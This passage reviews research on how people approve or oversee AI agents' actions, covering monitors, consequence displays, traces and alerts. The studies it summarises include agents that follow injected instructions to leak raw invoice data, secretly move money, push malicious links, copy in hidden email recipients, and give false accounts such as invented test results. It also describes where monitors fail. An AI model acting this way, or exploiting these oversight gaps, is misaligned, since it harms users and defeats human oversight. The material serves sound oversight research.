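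When the model's main answer was right, the suggestions raised people's accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%. When it was wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, but that gain of 5.3 percentage points could easily be due to chance (95% interval: −2 to 13 points). Overall, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, only about level with the model's 37.7%.

People adopted the model's suggestion in 77% of cases when the model was right and in 61% when it was wrong. Unlike the full output in Jain's experiment, the suggestions did not lower accuracy when the model was wrong, possibly because people got fewer than one in five of those questions right without help, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Xu and colleagues had no group that saw only one suggestion, so it is unclear whether the second one helped.

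People may not have given the second suggestion much attention. Xu and colleagues read through the 20 questions, across all the tasks, that most people got wrong even though one of the suggestions was correct. In the science and reasoning questions among them, the correct answer was often the second suggestion, which suggests that people had settled on the first. With so few questions, this is only weak evidence. If a prompt gives the case for an action and the case against it, people might likewise settle on whichever comes first, and the prompt's designer could test this by varying the order.

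The suggestions seem to have helped where they were easy to check. On questions about long stories, accuracy rose from 35% to 54%, though there were only 16 questions. Someone with a possible answer in mind can look for the passage that confirms it. On tedious problems, such as long nested logical expressions, a wrong suggestion sometimes misled people who would have found the right answer alone. Checking it meant working through the whole expression, and they apparently used the suggestion as a shortcut.

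### What the selection leaves out

A monitor that shows only evidence still influences the decision, because it selects the evidence. In Jain's experiments, a program checked that each quotation matched its source word for word. This protected raters from invented quotations but not from a misleading selection of real ones. The raters could also open the full search results or run their own searches, which may be why the evidence did no harm when the AI was wrong. An approver who sees only one line from a report has less protection than those raters if the dangerous line is somewhere else.

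People do worse when the evidence they are shown is incomplete. For nearly one in five of the claims that Si and colleagues tested, the ten Wikipedia passages lacked some of the facts needed to judge the claim. People who relied on the passages were less accurate on those claims, in some conditions by a wide margin.

Xu and colleagues found a more complete failure in another part of their experiment, where GPT-5-mini broke each question into smaller ones, passed the ones it was unsure about to people, and combined all the answers. This worked fairly well for questions that required several separate facts, but the final answer was wrong on all 17 transcripts of possible deception. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link, and the model produced ten questions about gardening, the supposed subject of the lesson. In another, an agent secretly moved money to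 an unauthorised account, and the model produced 14 questions about such things as spreadsheet columns and payment checks, but none about whether the agent was behaving suspiciously. A person could have confirmed that all the smaller answers were correct and still missed the theft.

Jain and colleagues could use confidence to decide which sentences needed a person's judgment, because their AI rater was right more often when it was more confident. On the deception transcripts, however, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. If a monitor of agents had the same weakness and asked a person only when its confidence was low, some of its worst mistakes would go unreviewed.

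One set of these transcripts is closer to an approver's work than fact-checking is. It shows agents carrying out ordinary office tasks, some while secretly doing something harmful. The model classified 57.8% of the 64 test transcripts correctly, compared with 42.2% for a majority vote of unaided people. People tended to catch familiar kinds of misconduct that the model missed, such as manipulation on social media, while the model tended to catch departures from the instructions that people missed, such as a wrong payment amount. A monitor that selects evidence by its own criteria for suspicion would show people more of what it already detects well.

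A designer could have ordinary software show the same facts for every action of a given type, such as the recipient and amount of each payment, so that the monitor doesn't choose all the evidence. The approver would then see a wrong amount even if the monitor had left it out. But a fixed list contains only the kinds of facts its designer thought to include. If an agent were posting a report to a website, the list could show that the site is public, but it would not reveal a password on page nine of the report.

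## Explaining what an agent's action would do

An action can also be unsafe when everything visible about it looks harmless. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, but sending the file would break the user's rule.

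An approver has to connect the request with the user's original instruction and the earlier step that filled the file to notice this, but an ordinary prompt shows only the request. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. They distinguish it from a local violation, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, which anyone who knows the rule can see in the request itself. Earlier steps can also make an alarming action harmless. For example, a command that deletes a whole folder looks dangerous unless the approver knows that the agent created the folder a minute ago to hold temporary files.

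### Four prompts for the same actions

Hossain and colleagues tested four approval prompts on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each prompt. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, 960 in all. Half of the proposed actions were legitimate and half broke the user's instruction. The agents handled email and calendars, cloud documents or purchases, in tasks of up to 12 steps.

The simplest prompt gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instruction and a full log of the agent's steps in order. The fourth, the consequence display, rearranged the facts from the third. It quoted the instruction at the top, showed the pending action beside the steps that led to it, and stated their combined effect just above the buttons. In the invoice case, it stated, "The attachment was built from raw invoice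 rows", and added that the action would send this file to the approved auditor. The approver could open the log entries behind the statement. The display gave no verdict, so she had to compare the effect with the instruction herself.

| Prompt | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Comprehension questions answered correctly | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
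| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact action, instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence display | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

From the plainest prompt to the consequence display, the approval rate fell by 31 percentage points for unsafe actions and only 6 for legitimate ones, so people became better at telling the two apart, not just stricter. But about three-quarters of the drop in unsafe approvals came from adding facts to the prompt, before presenting them as a consequence. Some of that drop may have occurred because the first two prompts left out the user's instruction. A volunteer who doesn't know that the auditor should get only totals has no reason to object to raw rows. An approver who wrote the instruction might gain less from seeing it again, unless she wrote it hours ago and has forgotten it.

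The last two prompts contained the same facts, so comparing them tests only the effect of how those facts were arranged. Volunteers approved 39 of 120 unsafe actions with the log and 29 of 120 with the consequence display. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the display (95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher). The display probably helped, but it may have made no difference. The small differences in comprehension and legitimate approvals could also be due to chance. The time saved, about five seconds per decision, is slightly better supported. Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

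Even with the faster arrangement, an approver with forty prompts a day would spend about 22 minutes on them with the consequence display, compared with 11 minutes with the short description. Volunteers also rated both fuller prompts as much more demanding. Half of the actions they saw were violations, a far higher share than in ordinary work.

The consequence display seemed to help with both local and cumulative violations, and in the 12-step tasks, where a log is most tedious to read. It did not help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such unsafe actions with each prompt, though 30 decisions per prompt are too few to be sure that the display failed. One sentence may be too short to explain such a chain. Suppose the agent copied the invoice rows into a worksheet, merged the worksheet into a draft, and exported the draft as report.csv. An approver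 who reads only that the file came from raw rows cannot easily see how, and may not believe it. Hossain and colleagues suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step account for these cases.

### Finding errors in the record of a long task

Many agent products give the user a trace, a running record of the agent's plans, actions and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people find errors in the traces of a web-browsing agent. Each of its three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the second and third, participants judged answers the agent had already produced, so those results are more about spotting mistakes than approving actions.

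In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and followed its ordinary trace. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. The most common cause was that the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only half of the affected participants noticed. In another task, the log listed three items in a shopping cart that contained two, and the participant believed the log.

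The second study compared three shorter summaries of a trace: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a paragraph with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the paragraph and 65% with the checklist. This ranking is weak evidence because each design came with different tasks and had only about two dozen judgements of wrong answers. Participants' written comments are more informative, and show that many accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because a plan can be sensible even when the agent carried out one of its steps badly.

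For the third study, the researchers built the checklist and assumptions into the trace and linked each item to its evidence. Each participant judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new display. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
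| Average time when people correctly rejected a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy was two judgements out of 48. People found errors about 40 seconds faster with the new display, but with so few participants that could also be due to chance. The rise in confidence among people who had missed an error is a little better supported. It is also more worrying, because a confident approver may see no need to ask a colleague.

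Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the display's green ticks may have helped raise participants' confidence, but they did not test a version without them. The researchers prepared the checklists by hand and deliberately followed the agent's account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly recorded it as met. Participants could also use the web, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a difference in accuracy between the two displays.

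People can also check a lot and still miss the problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people wrote small programs with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not catch. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

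In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the supplied tests, but in 23 of those the extra check was general, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own work. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's balance but ignored them. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should then be zero, but testing a cancelled charge would not. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they failed to see what it meant.

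A statement such as "This program leaves refunds out of the balance" would have supplied the one fact that mattered, which the general checks lacked. This is the best argument for describing consequences, but it depends on the monitor being able to identify the relevant fact.

### From a static notice to an interrupting alert

A visible failure seems to make people check the next task more carefully, though perhaps not for long. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task without a defect came in between. The second group had only six people, so the effect may last longer than it appears to.

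*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared three warnings that could draw attention in the same way. Its 303 participants used AI agents for everyday and professional tasks, and the researchers had tampered with the agents to make them mislead users. One group saw a single notice at the start, another saw a small reminder beside every response, and the third got an alert when the agent's output was suspicious and had to acknowledge it before continuing.

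Afterwards, 8.6% of those who had seen the notice reported something unusual or were unsure, compared with 20.0% for the reminder and 25.0% for the alert. Fewer could explain what had gone wrong (2.7% with the notice and 17.2% with the alert). The paper gives conflicting group sizes, about 100 each in one place and 183, 60 and 60 in another. With either set of sizes, the alert clearly did better than the notice, but its advantage over the reminder could be due to chance.

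Besides interrupting people, the alert showed them when to look, much as a monitor's bare verdict does, because it appeared at the suspicious moment. But three-quarters of those who got it reported nothing unusual. The benefit depended heavily on the task. For cover letters and web searches, where mistakes were fairly easy to check, the share who noticed something was 6% and 10% with the notice and 40% and 50% with the alert. For travel bookings and email, which took more work to check, it was 8% and 9% with the notice and 15% with the alert. Approvers who have been interrupted still need something they can check in the time they are willing to spend.

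Every task in the experiment involved a deception, so the results do not show how often an alert would make people suspect an honest agent. Participants who missed the deception often trusted the agent more afterward, especially if they had seen reminders or alerts, because they took these warnings as a sign that the system was well protected. Merely including a monitor in a prompt could reassure people in the same way.

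### Who writes the description

The easiest source for a description of an action is the agent itself. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they supervise agents partly in advance, by setting limits and working out a plan with the agent. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated such a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. But a plan describes what the agent intends at the start. The plan for the invoice task would have looked fine, because the agent encountered the hidden instructions only later.

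Agents also describe their work after doing it, for example in the written summaries that accompany pull requests (proposed code changes). *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports that agents' summaries matched the code about as well as people's did, with average similarity scores of 0.94 and 0.93 on one measure. However, a summary can be similar to the code overall and still omit the one change that matters. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) reports that agents were better than people at describing individual saved changes but worse at summarising a whole series of them. An approver needs a summary of the whole series to recognise a cumulative violation.

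An agent's account is least useful when something has gone wrong. Zhong and colleagues collected public reports of file misuse and looked at how the agents reacted. Where the reaction was known, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases, recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account, such as invented test results, in 11%. These cases come from reports of failures, so they do not show how honest agents usually are.

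An event log generated by ordinary software avoids this problem. Some approval prompts already show an action's effect this way. Wang and colleagues note that the coding agents Claude Code and Devin let users review a file edit as a comparison of the old and new text. A shell command is harder to preview because its effect depends on everything it runs.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that lets an agent's command run but holds back its changes until the user accepts them. If a routine-looking build command secretly edits the user's settings, the user sees the edited file in a list of changes before the edit takes effect. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks the user before a command opens a file such as a private login key. Agents that could see the effects of their own commands reversed the damage in 8 of 11 test tasks with hidden damage. In the other 3, the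 changes looked to the agent like part of the task, and they stayed on hold for the user to review. Users might miss those changes too, but the test counted only what the agents corrected. A file system also can't hold back a payment or an email.

The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built turns recorded events into sentences without reading the agent's own account. To avoid losing track of sensitive data, it treats every new file as derived from everything the agent used to write it. This is cautious but can be misleading. The agent has to add up the raw invoice rows to get the totals, so even a proper summary comes from raw rows. An approver who read only that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" might refuse the file the user wanted. She would have to open the log to find out whether the agent had copied the rows or added them up.

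### Whether monitors find the decision that matters

The experiment with the four prompts assumed that the consequence statements were correct. Hossain and colleagues tested separately whether their monitor could find violations by itself. It detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2%) and raised false alarms on 5 of 120 legitimate actions. It caught 95% of local violations and 86% of cumulative ones. It caught only 20% of the cumulative violations without its memory of how earlier steps had changed files and permissions, and 64% when the record had gaps. The cases were scripted variants of 24 attacks on clearly stated rules, so a monitor would probably score lower in ordinary work.

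Real instructions are often vaguer, and the important decision may be one the user never thought to mention. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests whether language models acting as monitors can find such decisions and the evidence for them. One part uses 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. For example, an agent might delete saved data while tidying up, although the user wanted to keep it. The monitor reads the session up to the objection, names the decision the user most needs to confirm, and cites one or two pieces of evidence.

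Eight models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of the sessions when they read the raw record. Sun and colleagues also used ordinary software to group the record by activity and link related parts, and with this version the range rose to 37% to 61%. Organising the record therefore seems to help monitors somewhat, as it may have helped the volunteers.

All of those sessions contained something the user needed to hear about. A further test mixed 50 such sessions with 50 that did not. The table shows how often three models raised an alert.

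| Monitor | Record | Alerts when the user needed to know | Alerts when the user did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Raw | 90% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Organised | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | Raw | 50% | 40% |
| Kimi K3 | Organised | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | Raw | 46% | 36% |
| GLM-5.3 | Organised | 54% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna raised an alert on almost everything, so its alerts were hardly informative. GLM-5.3 improved most with the organised record. If one session in ten contained a decision the user needed to know about, about 12% of GLM-5.3's alerts would be right with the raw record and 27% with the organised one. Even then, an approver would have to dismiss nearly three alerts for each useful one. Newer models may do better.

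Sun and colleagues traced these three models' mistakes and found that, in every failure on the real sessions, the relevant events were already in the model's input. The same was true of roughly 70% to 80% of failures in the benchmark's two other parts, which use software projects that the researchers altered. In these cases the models failed to identify which events mattered, like the programmers who produced a revealing test result and misread it. A complete and trustworthy record is therefore not enough to ensure a good description.

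Disclosure can be very useful when a monitor recognises the right fact. Sun and colleagues added their review method to Codex and had it choose the best version of a classifier, a program that sorts data into categories. One version scored 75.0%, and the original scored 71.7%. Without the review, Codex delivered the higher-scoring version and reported an improvement. With the review, Codex found that 8 of the 80 extra training examples came from the data used for scoring, told the user, and kept the original. This was one of five chosen cases, each run once with the review and once without, so it illustrates how the review can help but doesn't show how often it would.

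### When the consequence statement is wrong

Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but incorrect summary could produce the automation bias that their display is meant to counter. The display spares the approver from piecing together the agent's history, but piecing it together is how she would discover a mistake in the summary. Suppose that, in the invoice task, the monitor incorrectly describes the attachment as containing summary totals, exactly as the user instructed. The approver then has little reason to open the log, where an entry records that the agent selected raw rows. If she had been given the plain log instead, she would at least have had that entry in front of her.

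Leaving out the verdict gives the approver only limited protection. If the instruction is "summary totals only" and the monitor says the file contains summary totals, it has in effect given the only sensible answer. She can still reject the monitor's conclusion if she disagrees about what the rule means, but not if she has accepted a false account of the facts.

Hossain and colleagues therefore want the display to link every claim to the events behind it and to show where evidence is missing. Their monitor can return "unknown" as well as "allowed" or "violation", but it can report a gap in the evidence only if it detects one. Of the 13 violations it failed to identify, it marked 6 as unknown and missed the other 7, so an approver would have had no warning about those 7.

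The volunteers approved 24.2% of unsafe actions when the statements were correct. If approvers allowed every violation that the monitor missed and approved the rest at the volunteers' rate, they would approve about 29% of unsafe actions. If they also allowed every action marked unknown, they would approve about 32%, the same as with the plain log. The display's apparent advantage over the log could therefore depend on whether approvers stop when the monitor marks an action unknown.

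## Measuring whether a rationale improves decisions

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain and colleagues call for a further study that gives people deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries and measures whether they notice. An experiment on rationales would also need to include wrong verdicts, because when the monitor is right, people who understand its rationale and people who simply trust it would make the same decision.

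### An experiment with right and wrong verdicts

A researcher could randomly assign each person one of four kinds of approval prompt: the exact action alone, the action with evidence (such as the destination's visibility setting), the action with the monitor's verdict, or the action with the verdict and the rationale. Each person would see only one kind, so habits formed with one could not affect decisions with another. Everyone would judge the same mix of actions, covering the four cases below.

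| Action | Monitor's verdict | Right decision | What people's answers show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | "Unsafe" | Deny | Whether they heed a good warning |
| Unsafe | "Safe" | Deny | Whether they still check after a reassurance |
| Safe | "Safe" | Allow | Whether ordinary work gets through |
| Safe | "Unsafe" | Allow | Whether they can overrule a false alarm |

The researcher should sort answers by what the monitor concluded, even for people who are not shown its verdict. This shows how many of the monitor's mistakes people catch without its advice. If people who don't see the verdict deny half of the unsafe actions that the monitor wrongly passes, and people who do see it deny only a fifth, then the verdict has led people to miss dangers they would have caught alone.

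The researcher also needs to know how well the monitor does without approvers, when software carries out every verdict, because approvers might do better with a rationale than without one and still do worse than the monitor.

A rationale such as "the destination is public" gives people a fact as well as an argument, so if they decide better with a rationale than with a bare verdict, either could be the reason. To separate the two, a study could show another group the verdict and the same facts without the argument. If that group did equally well, the argument would have added nothing. The study should also take its wrong rationales from a monitor's real mistakes. If researchers reversed some verdicts instead, they would have to invent arguments for them, and these might be easier or harder to see through than the monitor's own.

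No published experiment appears to have done this with people approving agents' actions. Hossain's prompts contained no verdict, and the prompts in Yan's study made no recommendation. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) compared different accounts of the same action, but its approvers were simulations and language models. In one attack, an agent emailed a report to the user's boss and secretly copied in an outsider. All 15 language models approved the email when they read the agent's own description, which left out the copy, but all refused when they read a card naming both recipients, which trusted software had built from the action itself.

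Across all the attacks, the trusted card raised the models' catch rate from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. Kodathala and colleagues state that these results are not evidence of how often people catch attacks. The misleading text came from the agent under review, and a separate monitor's rationale might be more reliable.

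The missing experiment would need many participants if it included dangerous actions that the monitor catches as well as those it misses. A researcher needs about 90 decisions in each group about unsafe actions the monitor passes to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 30% in how often people stop them. Anthropic gave each of its 1,053 testers one dangerous command, and its classifier missed 116 of the commands. At that rate, each group would need about 800 people. Using only actions that the monitor is known to pass wrongly would make the experiment much smaller.

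### Telling better judgement from greater readiness to deny

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for signs of trouble among many harmless events. Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell the two apart from how readily they raise an objection. For approvals, let H be the share of unsafe actions that people deny and F the share of harmless actions that they deny. The two measures are

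d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2.

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The first measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is how well people can tell safe actions from unsafe ones. It is 0 when people deny both kinds equally often. The second, c, is the criterion, which is higher when people need more suspicion before they deny an action.

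Hossain and colleagues did not report these measures, but their approval rates are enough to calculate them. The values below pool the answers of the 20 people who used each prompt.

| Prompt | Unsafe actions denied | Legitimate actions denied | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Exact action, instruction and log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
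| Consequence display | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

With the consequence display, people were better at telling unsafe actions from legitimate ones (a higher d′) than with the short description, and they were also readier to deny actions. If only their readiness to deny had changed, they would have denied about 67% of unsafe actions and 21% of legitimate ones. The higher d′ explains why they actually denied more of the unsafe actions and fewer of the legitimate ones than that.

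These figures are rough. If all the decisions were independent, the 95% interval for the rise in d′ from the short description to the consequence display would be about 0 to 1.1. For the much smaller rise from the log to the consequence display, it would be −0.4 to 0.7. Pooling also mixes strict people with lenient ones, which usually makes d′ look lower than it is for a typical person.

The best criterion depends on how common danger is and how much each mistake costs. Let p be the share of actions that are unsafe, M the cost of allowing an unsafe action and D the cost of denying a harmless one. Under the usual assumptions of the theory, the criterion with the lowest average cost is

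ln[(1 − p)D / (pM)] / d′.

Half the actions in Hossain's study were unsafe, so if approving an unsafe action is as bad as denying a safe one, the best criterion was 0. If only one action in 1,000 is unsafe and the two mistakes are still equally bad, someone with a d′ of 1.77 should have a criterion of about 3.9, which means approving almost everything. If, at that same rate, approving an unsafe action is 1,000 times as bad as denying a safe one, the best criterion is about 0 again. A rationale that only makes people stricter can therefore help where they have been too lenient.

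A higher d′ among people who see the monitor's verdict doesn't prove that they are judging better. In its own tests, Hossain's monitor detected 89.2% of violations and raised false alarms on 4.2% of legitimate actions, a d′ of about 3.0. Approvers who copied its verdicts without reading anything would also score about 3.0. To find out whether approvers are checking the actions themselves, a researcher has to look separately at the cases the monitor gets wrong.

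### How an average can hide the loss of independent checking

Suppose a monitor has recall r, meaning that it warns about a share r of unsafe actions. Let a be the share of unsafe actions that approvers deny when it warns them, and b the share they deny when it wrongly says "safe". The share of all unsafe actions that they stop is

ra + (1 − r)b.

Suppose a monitor has a recall of 0.89, and approvers who see only its verdicts stop 80% of the unsafe actions it flags (a) and 50% of those it misses (b). Overall, they stop 76.7% of unsafe actions. If adding a rationale raises a to 82.5% and lowers b to 30%, they still stop 76.7%. The 2.5-point gain in a offsets the 20-point loss in b because the monitor flags about eight times as many unsafe actions as it misses.

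An experimenter who reported only the total would conclude that the rationale made no difference, even though people were catching far fewer of the monitor's mistakes. This loss would matter more if the monitor missed more unsafe actions. When Hossain and colleagues tried attacks adapted to their monitor, its recall on cumulative violations fell from 86% to 75%. If r were 0.75 in the example, approvers would stop 72.5% of unsafe actions with the verdict alone and 69.4% with the rationale.

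A real experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) came close to this pattern. Participants received AI advice based on several kinds of data, with or without a written explanation. Explanations raised the share of decisions in which people relied on the AI appropriately by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overruled it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even so, the overall gain is not evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

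The formula also shows that approvers stop more unsafe actions than the monitor would alone only when (1 − r)b is greater than r(1 − a). In the example, the monitor alone would stop 89% of unsafe actions, but the approvers stop only 76.7% because they overrule many of its correct warnings. Even if they ignored just 5% of its correct warnings, they would have to catch at least 40% of the unsafe actions it passed to match the monitor.

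Approvers can still be worth having if they rescue enough harmless actions from false alarms, so an experiment has to count needless denials too. With the same symbols as before, the average cost of mistakes per action is

p(1 − H)M + (1 − p)FD.

Compared with the log, people who used the consequence display denied 8.3 percentage points more of the unsafe actions and 1.7 points more of the legitimate ones. That looks like a good trade-off when half the actions are unsafe. If one action in 1,000 were unsafe and the rates stayed the same, people reviewing 100,000 actions would stop about 8 more unsafe actions and deny about 1,700 more legitimate ones. The display would then be worthwhile only if an unsafe action did at least 200 times as much harm as a needless denial. People would probably act differently if unsafe actions were that rare, so a researcher should not assume that rates from a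 balanced experiment would still apply.

### Separate measures for following and resisting advice

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) ask people for an answer before and after showing them the AI's advice, and count only the cases in which the first answer differs from the advice.

They then calculate two shares. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person ends up right, among those where she was wrong at first and the advice was right. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which she keeps her answer, among those where she was right at first and the advice was wrong. The approver in the earlier example switched to the monitor's verdict in 9 of 15 cases where it was right and 4 of 5 where it was wrong, so her relative AI reliance is 60% and her relative self-reliance is 20%.

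Schemmer and colleagues used these measures in an experiment in which about 200 people decided whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI's advice was right on exactly half of the 16 reviews each person judged. One group also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the AI. Relative AI reliance was 38.9% with the highlighting and 29.6% without it. Relative self-reliance was 69.5% with the highlighting and 71.9% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

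Schemmer and colleagues argue that the highlighting did not simply make people follow more advice, because self-reliance did not fall significantly. The experiment was too small to support that argument. Its results are consistent with anything from a fall in self-reliance of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 5, so the true fall could be as large as the gain in AI reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports a clearer trade-off. People shown similar examples as explanations had higher relative AI reliance than people shown the features that influenced the AI, but lower relative self-reliance than people shown no explanation.

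For approvals, researchers should also calculate each measure separately for safe and unsafe actions. An approver who overrules a monitor's false alarm and one who overrules its false reassurance both show self-reliance, but only the second stops a dangerous action.

Asking people for an answer before they see the monitor's verdict also changes what the experiment measures. The radiologists who judged X-rays before seeing an AI's opinion rarely changed their minds afterwards. Most approval prompts would show the verdict at once. A researcher could therefore ask a randomly chosen half of each group for a first answer and give the other half an ordinary prompt. The second half would show how people behave with an ordinary prompt, and the first half's initial answers could be used to estimate how the second half would have done without the monitor.

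Other measures are worth recording besides whether people decide correctly. Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish how well people think they are overseeing an agent, what they do to check it, and whether they find the problem. In their experiment, confidence was about the same across tasks even though the share of defects found varied a lot, so confidence is a poor measure of whether decisions are correct.

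### Planted test cases

A company can also test approvers during their ordinary work by planting actions that it already knows should be approved or rejected. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) calls it the "rubber-stamp effect" when people blindly trust a language model's judgements. To detect this effect, the company must include cases where the monitor's verdict is wrong, such as an unsafe upload with a plausible rationale for calling it safe, or a harmless upload with a convincing false warning. Software would have to block the unsafe actions even if the approver allowed them, as it did in Anthropic's experiment.

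Suppose an approver answers forty prompts a day, and once every two working days a prompt contains a planted unsafe action that the monitor calls safe. She would see about ten of these in a month. If she could normally catch half of them, she would have about a one in 1,000 chance of missing all ten, so ten misses would be strong evidence that she wasn't checking. Planting harmless actions that the monitor calls unsafe would similarly reveal an approver who denies whatever the monitor flags.

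Some planted cases could pair the right verdict with a rationale written for a different action. If approvers answered these exactly as they answered ordinary prompts, they would probably not be using the rationale's content. Amarasinghe and colleagues gave fraud analysts similar placebo explanations, but theirs were lists of factors rather than written reasons.

Planting a danger in one of every 80 prompts would make unsafe proposals more than ten times as common if real dangers made up only one in 1,000. Approvers who knew about the tests might look harder at every prompt. That could be good for safety, but the company could not then use the results to estimate how the same people would behave without tests. It could measure this effect by varying the number of planted cases between teams.

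### Conditions that a short experiment leaves out

Hossain's volunteers made only 12 decisions each in sessions of about 20 minutes. An approver might read rationales carefully for that long and ignore them by the end of a working week. A researcher should place the wrong verdicts at random points, both early and late in the experiment. The experiment should also run over several days, since attention to repeated warnings partly recovers overnight. A rationale may also get attention at first just because it is new.

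People with more at stake may not read more carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) describes a survey of 201 developers who work with coding agents. The 73% who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents did not report more careful approval than the others, even after adjustment for how much they used agents. The pattern was similar among the 65 developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm if they failed. These results are weaker evidence than records of real decisions because the developers described their own behaviour.

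Experienced people may also be careful about one part of the work and not another. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Some may have expected to catch any problem when they reviewed the code later, but that review cannot undo a deleted database or a published password. An experiment should therefore recruit people who approve such actions in their jobs, and use projects they know and care about.

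Results can also go out of date as people gain experience. In the fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues, unaided raters were right on 75.1% of all sentences in the first round and 82.7% in the last. The researchers measured an unaided group again in the last round and found that showing evidence no longer helped. If they had compared the last round's assisted raters with the first round's unaided ones, they might have credited the evidence with an improvement that came from practice. A company would similarly need to keep measuring approvals made without a rationale, and to repeat the comparison whenever it changed the monitor's model.

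### What the meta-analyses found

The largest reviews of experiments on people working with AI mostly cover tasks other than approving agents' actions, but they give some idea of how large an effect to expect. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. It measured effects in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring systems. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two working alone. Neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence significantly changed either result.

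The relative skill of the person and the AI mattered much more. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by an average of 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. In one experiment, people classified 81% of bird pictures correctly and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI 73%, and together they scored 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues, who discuss these results, suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. If that holds for approvals, a user who knows what she asked for may improve on the monitor's decisions, while someone who doesn't understand the command will probably make them worse.

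A newer analysis, unlike the earlier one, found that people improved more over working alone in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and by October had 1,955 results from 420 papers. The overall pattern was much the same as before: people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, and 0.35 worse than the better of people alone or AI alone.

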